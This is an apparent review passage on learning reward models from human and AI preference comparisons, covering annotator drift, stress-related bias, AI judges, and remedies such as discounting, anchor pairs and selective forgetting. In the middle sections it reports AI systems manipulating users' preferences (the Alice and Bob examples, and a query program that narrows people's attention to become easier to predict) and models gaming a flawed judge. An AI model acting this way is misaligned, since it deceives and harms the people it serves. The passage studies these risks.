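Some methods choose annotators as well as pairs. A statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes methods that send queries to the annotators whose expertise should be most useful. If a program judges expertise from an annotator's earlier answers, those answers again influence which questions that person receives.

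Mixed preferences in the pool may also explain why active selection brought no advantage with crowdworkers' labels in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. With a perfect simulated teacher, choosing queries by mutual information beat random selection for every learning method, but choosing them by disagreement or entropy did not help the two best methods. Mixed preferences are therefore not the only possible reason for active selection to fail.

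Earlier questions can still affect later judgements when a pool of annotators shares the work. If the program selects more borderline medical questions because the reward model is weakest on them, every annotator will see more of them that week. The vendor can shuffle the questions separately for each person so that they don't all see the same sequence. But the annotators still share an unusual mix of questions, and if that mix changes how they judge, it will tend to shift their judgements in the same direction.

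### Shifts shared by the whole pool

The answers from a pool of annotators can change even if no annotator changes their mind. Suppose one group chooses the shorter of two replies 70% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. With equal numbers of answers from each group, 55% of the pool's answers favour the shorter reply. If staff turnover reduces the first group's share to a fifth, the figure falls to 46%, and most answers now favour the longer reply.

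New guidelines can also change all annotators' answers at once, in which case the developer wants the new answers and should stop relying on the old ones. Changes in working conditions are harder to interpret because they may affect annotators' judgement unintentionally. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material could make annotators favour certain responses. They call this a rater state shift and describe it with a simple formula:

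observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the chance that an unaffected annotator prefers response A, f is the share of answers given under the altered conditions, and δ is the average change in the chance of choosing A under those conditions. If p₀ is 50%, a fifth of answers come from stressed annotators, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, annotators choose A 53% of the time overall.

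As with a question order that everyone shares, collecting more answers doesn't remove this shift. Increasing the number of independent answers from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error of the observed percentage from about 1.6 points to 0.16, but the expected result is still 53%.

Similarity between annotators makes the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula that divides the number of answers by 1 + (n − 1)ρ to get the effective number, where n is the group size and ρ is the correlation within each group. If 1,000 people work in teams of 200 and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 20.9 and their answers are equivalent to only about 48 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 7 points, well above the average shift, which is still 3 points.

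These numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, but doesn't measure any shift in annotators. Most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, whose work may be more distressing than comparing chatbot replies. The researchers predict that strained annotators would favour replies that offer immediate comfort and validation. To test this directly, they would need records of what each annotator had seen and when, and companies rarely publish these. They say it would count against the hypothesis if annotators' answers stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and guidelines.

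Active selection could affect such a shift through the questions it chooses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that judging replies about abuse, self-harm or violence might alter an annotator's state during a session. If a selection rule rates these replies as especially uncertain, it will show annotators more of them. This would create a feedback loop across the annotator pool, even though no individual's answers influence the next batch much.

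The timing of questions can also distort the result. Suppose annotators become 10 percentage points more likely to choose the warmer of two replies halfway through a project, whatever the topic. With random selection, about half of the answers on each topic come after the change, so the average shift is 5 points on every topic. An active program might ask most of its travel questions early and then concentrate on medical ones. If 10% of the travel answers and 90% of the medical answers come after the change, the average shift is 1 point for travel and 9 points for medicine. The reward model would then learn that people want extra warmth mainly in medical replies, even though the annotators had changed equally on both topics.

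### From a biased reward to a biased model

A small shift in annotators' choices can become a large shift in a language model's behaviour. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 50% corresponds to a score difference of zero and a preference of 53% to a difference of about 0.12. Developers commonly train the language model to earn high scores while applying a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If the training works perfectly, the chance of each response is

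new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. An extra score of 0.12 for response A therefore multiplies its odds against response B by exp(0.12 / λ).

Suppose a model would otherwise produce A and B equally often. With λ = 1, the factor is 1.13 and the model produces A 53% of the time, the same share as in the annotators' answers. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 3.3 and the share rises to 77%, so a weak penalty greatly amplifies a slight preference. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, because the model chooses between an enormous number of possible responses and the optimisation is imperfect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore treat the size of the effect as still to be measured.

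Oh and colleagues' experiments show that training against a flawed reward can badly degrade a model, even when the judge never changes. With the weakest judge, some trained models won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting versions but lost over 10 points of accuracy on the standard benchmarks. These models had learned to produce answers the judge preferred at the expense of their general abilities. This could happen with either active or random selection, because both relied on the same judge's verdicts.

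Developers often test a reward model on held-out answers from the same annotators who supplied its training data, so the test may miss a bias that affects both sets of answers. Suppose 48% of annotators would prefer A to B without the bias, but the bias raises this to 51%. A reward model that wrongly favours A will match 51% of the held-out answers, while one that correctly favours B will match only 49%. Zhao and Jun's test on held-out choices has this limitation. An external benchmark such as RewardBench 2 can reveal the problem if its labels don't share the bias.

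A better reward model doesn't always mean a better language model. Zhao and Jun leave the link between the two an open question. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, the pairs InfoMax selected produced a slightly better reward model than random pairs but a worse fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning used DPO, which doesn't use a reward model, so the result shows only that a set of pairs can suit reward-model training better than fine-tuning, or the reverse. A developer who tests selection rules only on reward-model accuracy could still choose one that makes the final model worse.

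### AI judges

Many developers now use language models to judge responses because they cost far less than people. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10, and an AI comparison less than a cent. At those prices, judging 60,000 pairs would cost at least $60,000 with people and less than $600 with AI.

An AI judge with fixed parameters and instructions does not drift. If the developer sends each query as a separate request, earlier queries can't influence later ones, so question order doesn't affect the answers. Placing many comparisons in one conversation could reintroduce order dependence, because the judge's input would include the earlier questions and its own answers. Updating the judge or rewriting its instructions midway could also shift all later answers at once, much as new guidelines could for a human team.

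The way responses are presented can still influence a judge with fixed parameters. Lambert cites research showing that language models are inconsistent evaluators and tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models. A judge that sees two responses together may also have a position bias. Melikidze and colleagues' judge rated each response separately, which avoids this problem but still allows length or style to affect the rating. Lambert notes that the opening words, length and formatting of a response can also influence people's choices, and that models trained on those choices can pick up the same biases.

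Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but more bias. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, a biased AI judge affects every answer, so f equals 1. If the judge is 5 percentage points too likely to choose the longer reply, the dataset shifts by 5 points, compared with 3 points in the example with stressed annotators. Asking the same judge again would not help. If it always gives the same answer to a pair, the correlation between its answers is 1, and repeating the question adds no information.

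Human biases can also reach a language model through an AI judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a judge trained on the choices of stressed annotators might pass on their preferences to a model that never learned from those annotators directly. They plan to look for signs of this in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose training included preference ratings from GPT-4o. They would compare versions from before and after preference training. This could show whether the predicted style became stronger, but not whether it originally came from stressed annotators.

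The low price of AI judgements also reduces the value of active selection. If active selection cuts the number of pairs needed to train a reward model from 60,000 to 40,000, the developer saves at least $20,000 with human annotators but less than $200 with an AI judge. The extra computation needed to select the pairs could easily cost more than that. Active selection is therefore most useful when people give the answers, but the most detailed comparisons of selection rules for language models have used AI judges.

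Some developers combine human and AI judgements by sending difficult pairs to people and the rest to an AI judge. Lambert reports that in some later work this gives better results than either source alone. This is also active selection, because the program's uncertainty determines which pairs people see. Human annotators would then spend most of their time on close comparisons, where participants in the kidney studies departed from their usual answer up to 20% of the time. They would also see few easy pairs, where a change in their answers would be a clear warning that something was wrong.

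## Methods that allow for changing answers

Suppose a participant judges pairs of kidney patients in March and again in April. In March, the participant gives one dependent as much weight as four years of waiting, but in April only as much as one year. Any method that handles this change has to settle which answers the reward model should match. Keswani and colleagues list four possible targets: the earlier preference, the later one, an average, or neither. They argue that the choice depends on why the answers changed.

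### Which answers to aim for

Early answers come before fatigue sets in and before many questions could influence the person. The latest answers may include what the person has learned since and are closest to what the person wants now. The forum post *Static vs dynamic alignment* calls a system statically aligned if it follows what someone wanted during training, and dynamically aligned if it follows what they want now. The post argues that dynamic alignment is preferable but that training is more likely to produce static alignment. Keswani and colleagues add that people will lose trust in a system that misses legitimate changes in their moral views.

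Averaging works well if the answers vary only at random, because the errors largely cancel out, but it works badly if the person has changed their mind. In the average of the March and April weights, a dependent counts as much as two and a half years of waiting, a view the participant may never have held.

A developer could also aim for the judgement that a person endorses on reflection, for example by showing them two of their conflicting answers and asking which one they stand by. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people who keep weighing many features and often change their answers. This takes extra time, and how the program presents the conflict may influence the reply. Reflection also doesn't always help, since instructions to think about both sides did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment.

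All of these targets assume that the person already has a preference. If people construct their preferences as they answer, their first answers may be provisional. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a developer should then keep asking questions and aim for the preferences the person eventually forms. But those preferences may depend on which questions the program selects.

### When the questions shape the preferences

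*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The assistant can follow either her earlier request or her current one. The problem gets harder if the assistant can change what she wants. If its developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well.

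In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and would score the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, three steps total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by converting him, even though he objected at the start.

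Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets for a system that can influence preferences:

| Target | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Initial | Those at the start | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Final | Those at the end | Allows any influence that the person ends up approving of |
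| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | One set that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose the set |
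| Unambiguous improvement | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | May permit only inaction |

They conclude that each target either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it can resemble the initial target. Standard training of language models on human comparisons is closer to the final target, because people judge a response after reading it, and a flattering or misleading response can win their approval. Regular retraining may not help, because if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer collects new answers, he will ask for more of them.

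Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence applies to the selection of comparison queries, though they don't discuss query selection themselves. By their definition, a system influences someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system. A group that answers only a few test questions, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would provide an estimate of how preferences develop without the system. The forum post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* similarly notes that in reward learning the AI system supplies the material that people judge.

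A selection rule based on mutual information does not reward changing people's preferences, because it calculates the value of each question as if the weights were fixed. The questions may still change preferences as a side effect, as the trolley cases did. The risk is greater if a developer trains the selection program itself and rewards it for correctly predicting later answers. People who rely on a single feature are easier to predict, so the program could raise its score by repeatedly asking about dependents until the participant considers little else.

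Planning only one question ahead limits this kind of strategy but doesn't rule it out. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a recommender system an immediate click but later loses the user's trust. A system that plans only one step ahead would choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would not.

### Giving old answers less weight

If the target is the person's current preference, the simplest remedy is to count old answers for less. *Right Now, Wrong Then* does this by adding a weight to the usual loss:

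loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(answer at time t)

Here T is the current time step, t is the time step of the answer, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the newest answer has a weight of 1, one from 14 steps earlier about a half, and one from 45 steps earlier about a tenth. As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The price is a smaller effective sample, which a standard formula puts at

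effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

With 100 time steps and γ = 0.95, the effective sample size is about 39 steps' worth of answers. If preferences were stable, this discounting would lose the equivalent of 61% of the data and make the standard errors 1.6 times as large.

The researchers tested discounting by simulating drift in existing datasets. In one test, they labelled pairs of responses with one reward model up to a certain time and with another afterwards, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When the switch came late and affected most of the pairs, discounting was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than methods that weight all answers equally. In a second test, the answers to survey questions moved gradually from typical American views to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without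 it. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the language model could learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

When preferences didn't change, discounting did as well as the standard method. This is encouraging, but the experiment used 10,000 training pairs, and the equivalent of about 3,900 may have been enough. Discounting may work less well when someone answers only 60 questions in a session, because losing part of such a small dataset matters more.

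In tests on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers also gave the method some help by setting γ with a formula that included the time of the change, which a developer wouldn't normally know. An exact value may not be essential, because final accuracy in a smaller synthetic test was similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9. However, that test had 20 answers at every time step.

The researchers also proved an upper bound on the loss in reward for a simplified model of drifting preferences. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of answers, compared with the square root for standard methods when preferences are stable. Halving it therefore takes 16 times as many answers instead of four times as many.

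Discounting could address one of the problems in Keswani and colleagues' simulations, where a late change left most of the answers out of date. Suppose a simulated participant switches to entirely new weights after 30 of 50 queries. The same rough calculation as before gives these results:

| γ | Effective number of answers | Weight on the 20 new answers | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
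| 1 (no discounting) | 50 | 40% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 33 | 69% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 19 | 88% | 96% |

The last column does not include sampling error, which grows as the effective number of answers falls. Nineteen answers are very few for estimating ten weights, so the real accuracy at γ = 0.90 could be well below 96%.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* used fixed datasets, so it doesn't show how discounting would work with active selection. In principle, as the evidence about a feature ages, the estimate of its weight should become less certain, making the selection rule more likely to choose questions about it again. That would help after a real change in the participant's judgements, but a stable participant would keep getting questions about features whose weights had already been well estimated.

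### Discarding old answers

A sliding window keeps the most recent answers at full weight and drops the rest. In the synthetic test in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, a window of the ideal length eventually matched discounting but needed more training steps.

The error-free bisection program described earlier got stuck near 0.31 after the participant's threshold moved from 0.30 to 0.70. It would recover if it used only a window of the last five answers. After four more questions, the answer that set the upper limit would drop out of the window, and the next question would jump to 0.66. Three answers later, the estimate would be 0.70. However, if a stable participant happened to choose the same way five times in a row, one of the limits would also drop out, and the program would have to search for it again.

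Danaf and colleagues showed that discarding early answers can bias models that combine several people's answers if the early answers determined the later questions. Discounting early answers carries a similar risk, because an answer with almost no weight is nearly the same as a missing one. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing new questions at random for a while after discarding the old answers.

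### How much harder changing preferences make the task

Research on dueling bandits includes work on programs that choose their own comparisons while preferences change. The program repeatedly picks two of K options and learns only which one wins. Its regret is the total shortfall from not picking the best option every time. If preferences change, regret is measured against whichever option is best at each moment.

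Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved limits on this regret for two ways of measuring change. Over T rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are

regret with S sudden switches: √(S × K × T)

regret with total variation V: V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

With 10 options and 1,000 rounds, one switch gives a value of 100 and four switches give 200. Regret therefore doubles when the number of switches quadruples. For gradual change, regret doubles when the total amount of change grows eightfold. If changes keep arriving at a steady rate, S and V both grow in proportion to T, and so does the regret, so the average loss per round doesn't fall as the program runs longer.

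*ANACONDA* (2022) criticises the count of switches as too pessimistic. For example, a person might reverse their ranking of two poor options without changing which option is best. The paper also points out that earlier methods needed to know the amount of change in advance, and aims to remove that requirement.

These methods aim to pick good options, whereas a reward model must also score poor ones correctly. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, two selection rules that look for the best response produced worse reward models than choosing pairs at random. The results on regret show how the problem gets harder as answers change more, but they don't provide a ready-made rule for choosing comparison queries.

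### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting and windows treat every feature alike. A person who starts to prefer longer replies may still care just as much about accuracy, and a program that forgets everything has to relearn how much accuracy matters to them. *PEARL* tries to avoid this by forgetting selectively.

The program predicts how a user will rate a response from 0 to 1, shows the response and records the prediction error. For each user it keeps a running average:

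new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

If the old average is 0.10 and the latest error is 0.50, the new average is 0.38. Because the error was above the old average, the program also raises its uncertainty estimates for responses with similar features, which makes it more likely to try them again. The estimates for other responses stay the same, and no estimate can exceed the value it had before any data was collected.

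The researchers tested this on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, by suddenly reversing all the ratings of half the users. By the end, the average rating was 0.641 with selective forgetting and 0.601 with a greedy program that always showed the response with the highest predicted rating. The best sliding window reached 0.560, slightly above the 0.542 from picking responses at random. With stable users, the selective and greedy programs scored almost the same, at 0.681 and 0.684.

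The test doesn't fully match the motivating example. The affected users reversed all their ratings, including any that depended on accuracy, so the change was partial only in that half the users stayed the same. The result shows that the method can focus on the users who have changed, but it's weaker evidence that it can tell which of one person's preferences have changed.

Close comparisons would also give this kind of error tracker little information about whether a person's judgements have changed. If the model gives each option a 50% chance, its error is 0.5 whichever one the person picks. If it gives one option a 95% chance and the person picks the other, the error is 0.95, but active selection seldom asks about such pairs. A program that selects close comparisons therefore needs to include some other questions to detect a change.

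### Random queries and anchor pairs

Choosing some questions at random would produce answers that could contradict the old estimate. After the change in the bisection example, 40% of random questions would have contradicted it. If one question in five were random, a contradiction would appear about once every 12 or 13 questions. A change that reversed only 5% of choices would produce one every 100 questions, which would probably be hard to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency.

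It is hard to decide how many random questions to include. *PEARL* proves that no fixed rate of exploration is best both when preferences are stable and when they shift. The proof is about a program that gives users a worse response whenever it explores, whereas a random comparison only uses up a question. But the trade-off is similar, since a share of random questions that is wasteful for someone with stable preferences may be too small for someone who has just changed their mind.

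An anchor pair is a comparison that the program repeats at planned intervals, like the six repeated pairs in the kidney studies. Anchors use up questions, accounting for 12 of the 60 in each session of the larger kidney study. Someone who remembers an earlier answer may also repeat it to be consistent, which would hide a change. Shuffling the features and the patients' positions each time makes this less likely.

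How strongly a reversed answer suggests a change in preferences depends on the pair. Suppose a participant gives their usual answer 99% of the time on an easy pair and 86% of the time on a contested one. If their preferences change so much that the two patients in a pair now seem equal, they will reverse their usual answer half the time. A reversal is then 50 times as likely after the change as before it on the easy pair, but only 3.6 times as likely on the contested pair. But it takes a much larger change in preferences to make an easy pair seem equal, so a good set of anchors would include pairs of several difficulties.

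Six pairs are too few to tell whether one person's judgements changed between sessions. If two answers to the same pair differ 21% of the time within a session and 35% of the time between sessions, six pairs would produce an average of 1.3 disagreements within a session and 2.1 between sessions. A gap that small could easily arise by chance. With hundreds of participants, the same average gap would be clear evidence of a change between sessions, though not of its cause.

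### Changing the order

Order effects need a different remedy, because a program that follows a person's latest answers perfectly can still pick up the influence of the latest questions. Experiments usually handle order effects by counterbalancing, or giving different people the same questions in different orders, but sequential active selection rules this out.

As a compromise, the program can choose ten questions at once and shuffle them before showing them to the participant. If the questions in each batch are varied, shuffling should remove much of the bias that long runs of similar questions caused in the earlier example of carry-over. As with any batch method, the program would need more questions overall.

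### Modelling attention

Another approach is to put the influence on a person's answers into the model. Merker and colleagues give each feature an attention level for each query:

P(A over B) = logistic(Σ attention × weight × feature difference)

An attention level of zero removes the feature from that choice. In the original kidney query, working hours, dependents and waiting time contributed −1.0, 1.2 and 0.4 to Patient A's lead, so the participant chose A 65% of the time. If the program asked the participant to focus only on dependents and they did so, the lead would be 1.2 and they would choose A 77% of the time. A standard model would account for the extra choices of A partly by lowering its weight on working hours, whereas the attention model would update only its weight on dependents.

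Merker and colleagues' robot first learned from demonstrations, which showed some of the person's goals more clearly than others. It then used active queries to learn about the neglected features. In simulations, starting with high uncertainty about those features improved the result by an average of 13% after five queries, compared with standard active selection. In the study with 12 people, starting this way helped more when the robot also asked participants to focus on particular features.

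The program sets the attention levels according to its own instructions. A model of carry-over would instead have to infer them from earlier questions. For example, it could increase the attention to working hours after several queries whose answers depended on them, and estimate the size of the increase from the data. This would suit the participant in an earlier example whose weight on working hours doubled after questions about employment. As with the simpler carry-over term described earlier, estimating the increase would require some random or shuffled queries.

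### Using response times

A choice shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. Response times can fill part of this gap. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of the options. The larger the gap between the scores, the faster the person tends to decide. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the model implies that

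A's lead = average choice / (2 × average response time)

In the model's units of time, a choice between tied options takes 0.25 on average, and a choice where one option leads by 3 takes 0.15. The slower reversals on contested kidney pairs fit this pattern.

Sun and colleagues trained models to infer a new person's preferences from a few example answers. In simulations with people unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model from 69% to 88%. For people similar to those in the training data, accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. They also used records from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods. With 16 example answers from each new kind of person, adding response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71%.

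These experiments test adaptation to new people, and nobody's preferences changed during them. Response times might also help a program interpret a reversal. If someone who used to favour Patient A now picks B, a quick choice suggests a settled new view more strongly than a slow one does. But quick answers can also result from carelessness or practice, and when people compare long chatbot replies, most of the response time may be reading time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to measure reliably.

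### Changing the instructions or the interface

A developer can also keep the model unchanged and try to get people to answer the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a delivery game with a fixed scoring system, then asked them to compare short routes. People may judge a route by the points it collects or by how close its decisions are to the best available. The two standards can favour different routes, and a reward model that assumes the wrong one will learn the wrong scores.

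For both standards, showing participants the relevant figure for each route made their choices fit the intended standard better, and so did training them to calculate it. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some standards and settings.

Better-fitting answers didn't always lead to better reward models. After training, the reward models improved for the standard based on good decisions but did comparatively poorly for the one based on points. When participants learned a standard in one game and applied it in another, only the training on points carried over. The researchers suspect that the standard based on good decisions, which is harder to calculate, tired participants. Those who had learned it reported more trouble focusing.

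The aim was to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This was easy in the game because participants took their goals from its scoring system. It is harder with moral questions. Teaching someone to compare patients by total years of life gained might make their answers more consistent, but it might also persuade them that years of life are what matters, in which case the developer would have chosen their goal for them.

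Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed an AI system would learn from them. A change in instructions could therefore shift answers just by reminding participants that their answers will train an AI system.

### Tests with active selection

Few of these tests combine changing preferences with active comparison queries:

| Remedy | Test | How the program got its answers |
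|---|---|---|
| Discounting and windows | Simulated drift in *Right Now, Wrong Then* | From fixed datasets |
| Bandit methods | Proofs by Saha and Gupta | From pairs it chose in order to find good options |
| Selective forgetting | Reversed ratings in *PEARL* | From responses it chose, which users rated one at a time |
| Anchor pairs | Repeated kidney pairs in the study by Keswani and colleagues | From pairs drawn at random, apart from the anchors |
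| Attention model | Simulations and 12 people in the study by Merker and colleagues | From active comparison queries |
| Response times | Simulations and food choices in the study by Sun and colleagues | From fixed datasets |
| Training and wording | People playing a game in the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | From pairs chosen without using earlier answers |

Merker and colleagues' study is the only one in the table that used active comparison queries with people, but its participants followed assigned goals that didn't change. An easy next step would be to repeat Keswani and colleagues' 2024 simulations with older answers discounted under both active and random selection. That would show whether active selection still loses its advantage over random selection after a large, late change.

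### Noise and real change call for opposite corrections

Noise-robust fitting allows for a certain share of wrong answers, so that a few unexpected answers don't overturn the pattern in the rest. It assumes that an unexpected recent answer may well be a mistake, whereas discounting assumes that it is probably right.

Suppose a participant has answered 40 similar questions and chosen the patient who had waited longer in 28 of them, or 70%. This could happen in two ways. In the first, the participant favours the longer wait 83% of the time throughout, but one answer in five is the reverse of what they meant. In the second, they favour it 90% of the time for 30 questions, then change their mind and favour it only 10% of the time. The table shows what each method would estimate on average:

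| Method | Stable preference with mistakes | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct current figure | 83% | 10% |
| Equal weights | 70% | 70% |
| Discounting with γ = 0.90 | 70% | 37% |
| Allowing for 20% mistakes | 83% | 83% |

Of the three methods, only discounting estimates the direction of the preference correctly after a real change. Allowing for mistakes gives a worse estimate than equal weighting, because it treats the new answers as errors and strengthens the outdated preference. When the participant's preference is stable, allowing for mistakes gives exactly the right figure. Discounting reduces the 40 answers to the equivalent of 18 in that case, and raises the chance of estimating that the participant favours the shorter wait from under 1% to about 3%.

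The order of the answers can help distinguish mistakes from a change of mind. If 12 of the 40 answers are unexpected, mistakes would be scattered throughout, while a change of mind would concentrate them near the end, for example with nine in the last ten questions. But this works only if the early and late questions are equally difficult. Active selection tends to choose harder questions as the estimate improves, so unexpected answers become more common even when the participant hasn't changed. Anchor pairs avoid this problem because they stay the same.

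Anchor pairs can show that a participant's answers have changed, but not why. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons and for feedback on what the system should aim for. To limit how often it asks, a program could wait until a participant has reversed their answers on several anchor pairs, then show them an early and a late answer to the same pair and ask which one they would want the system to follow.
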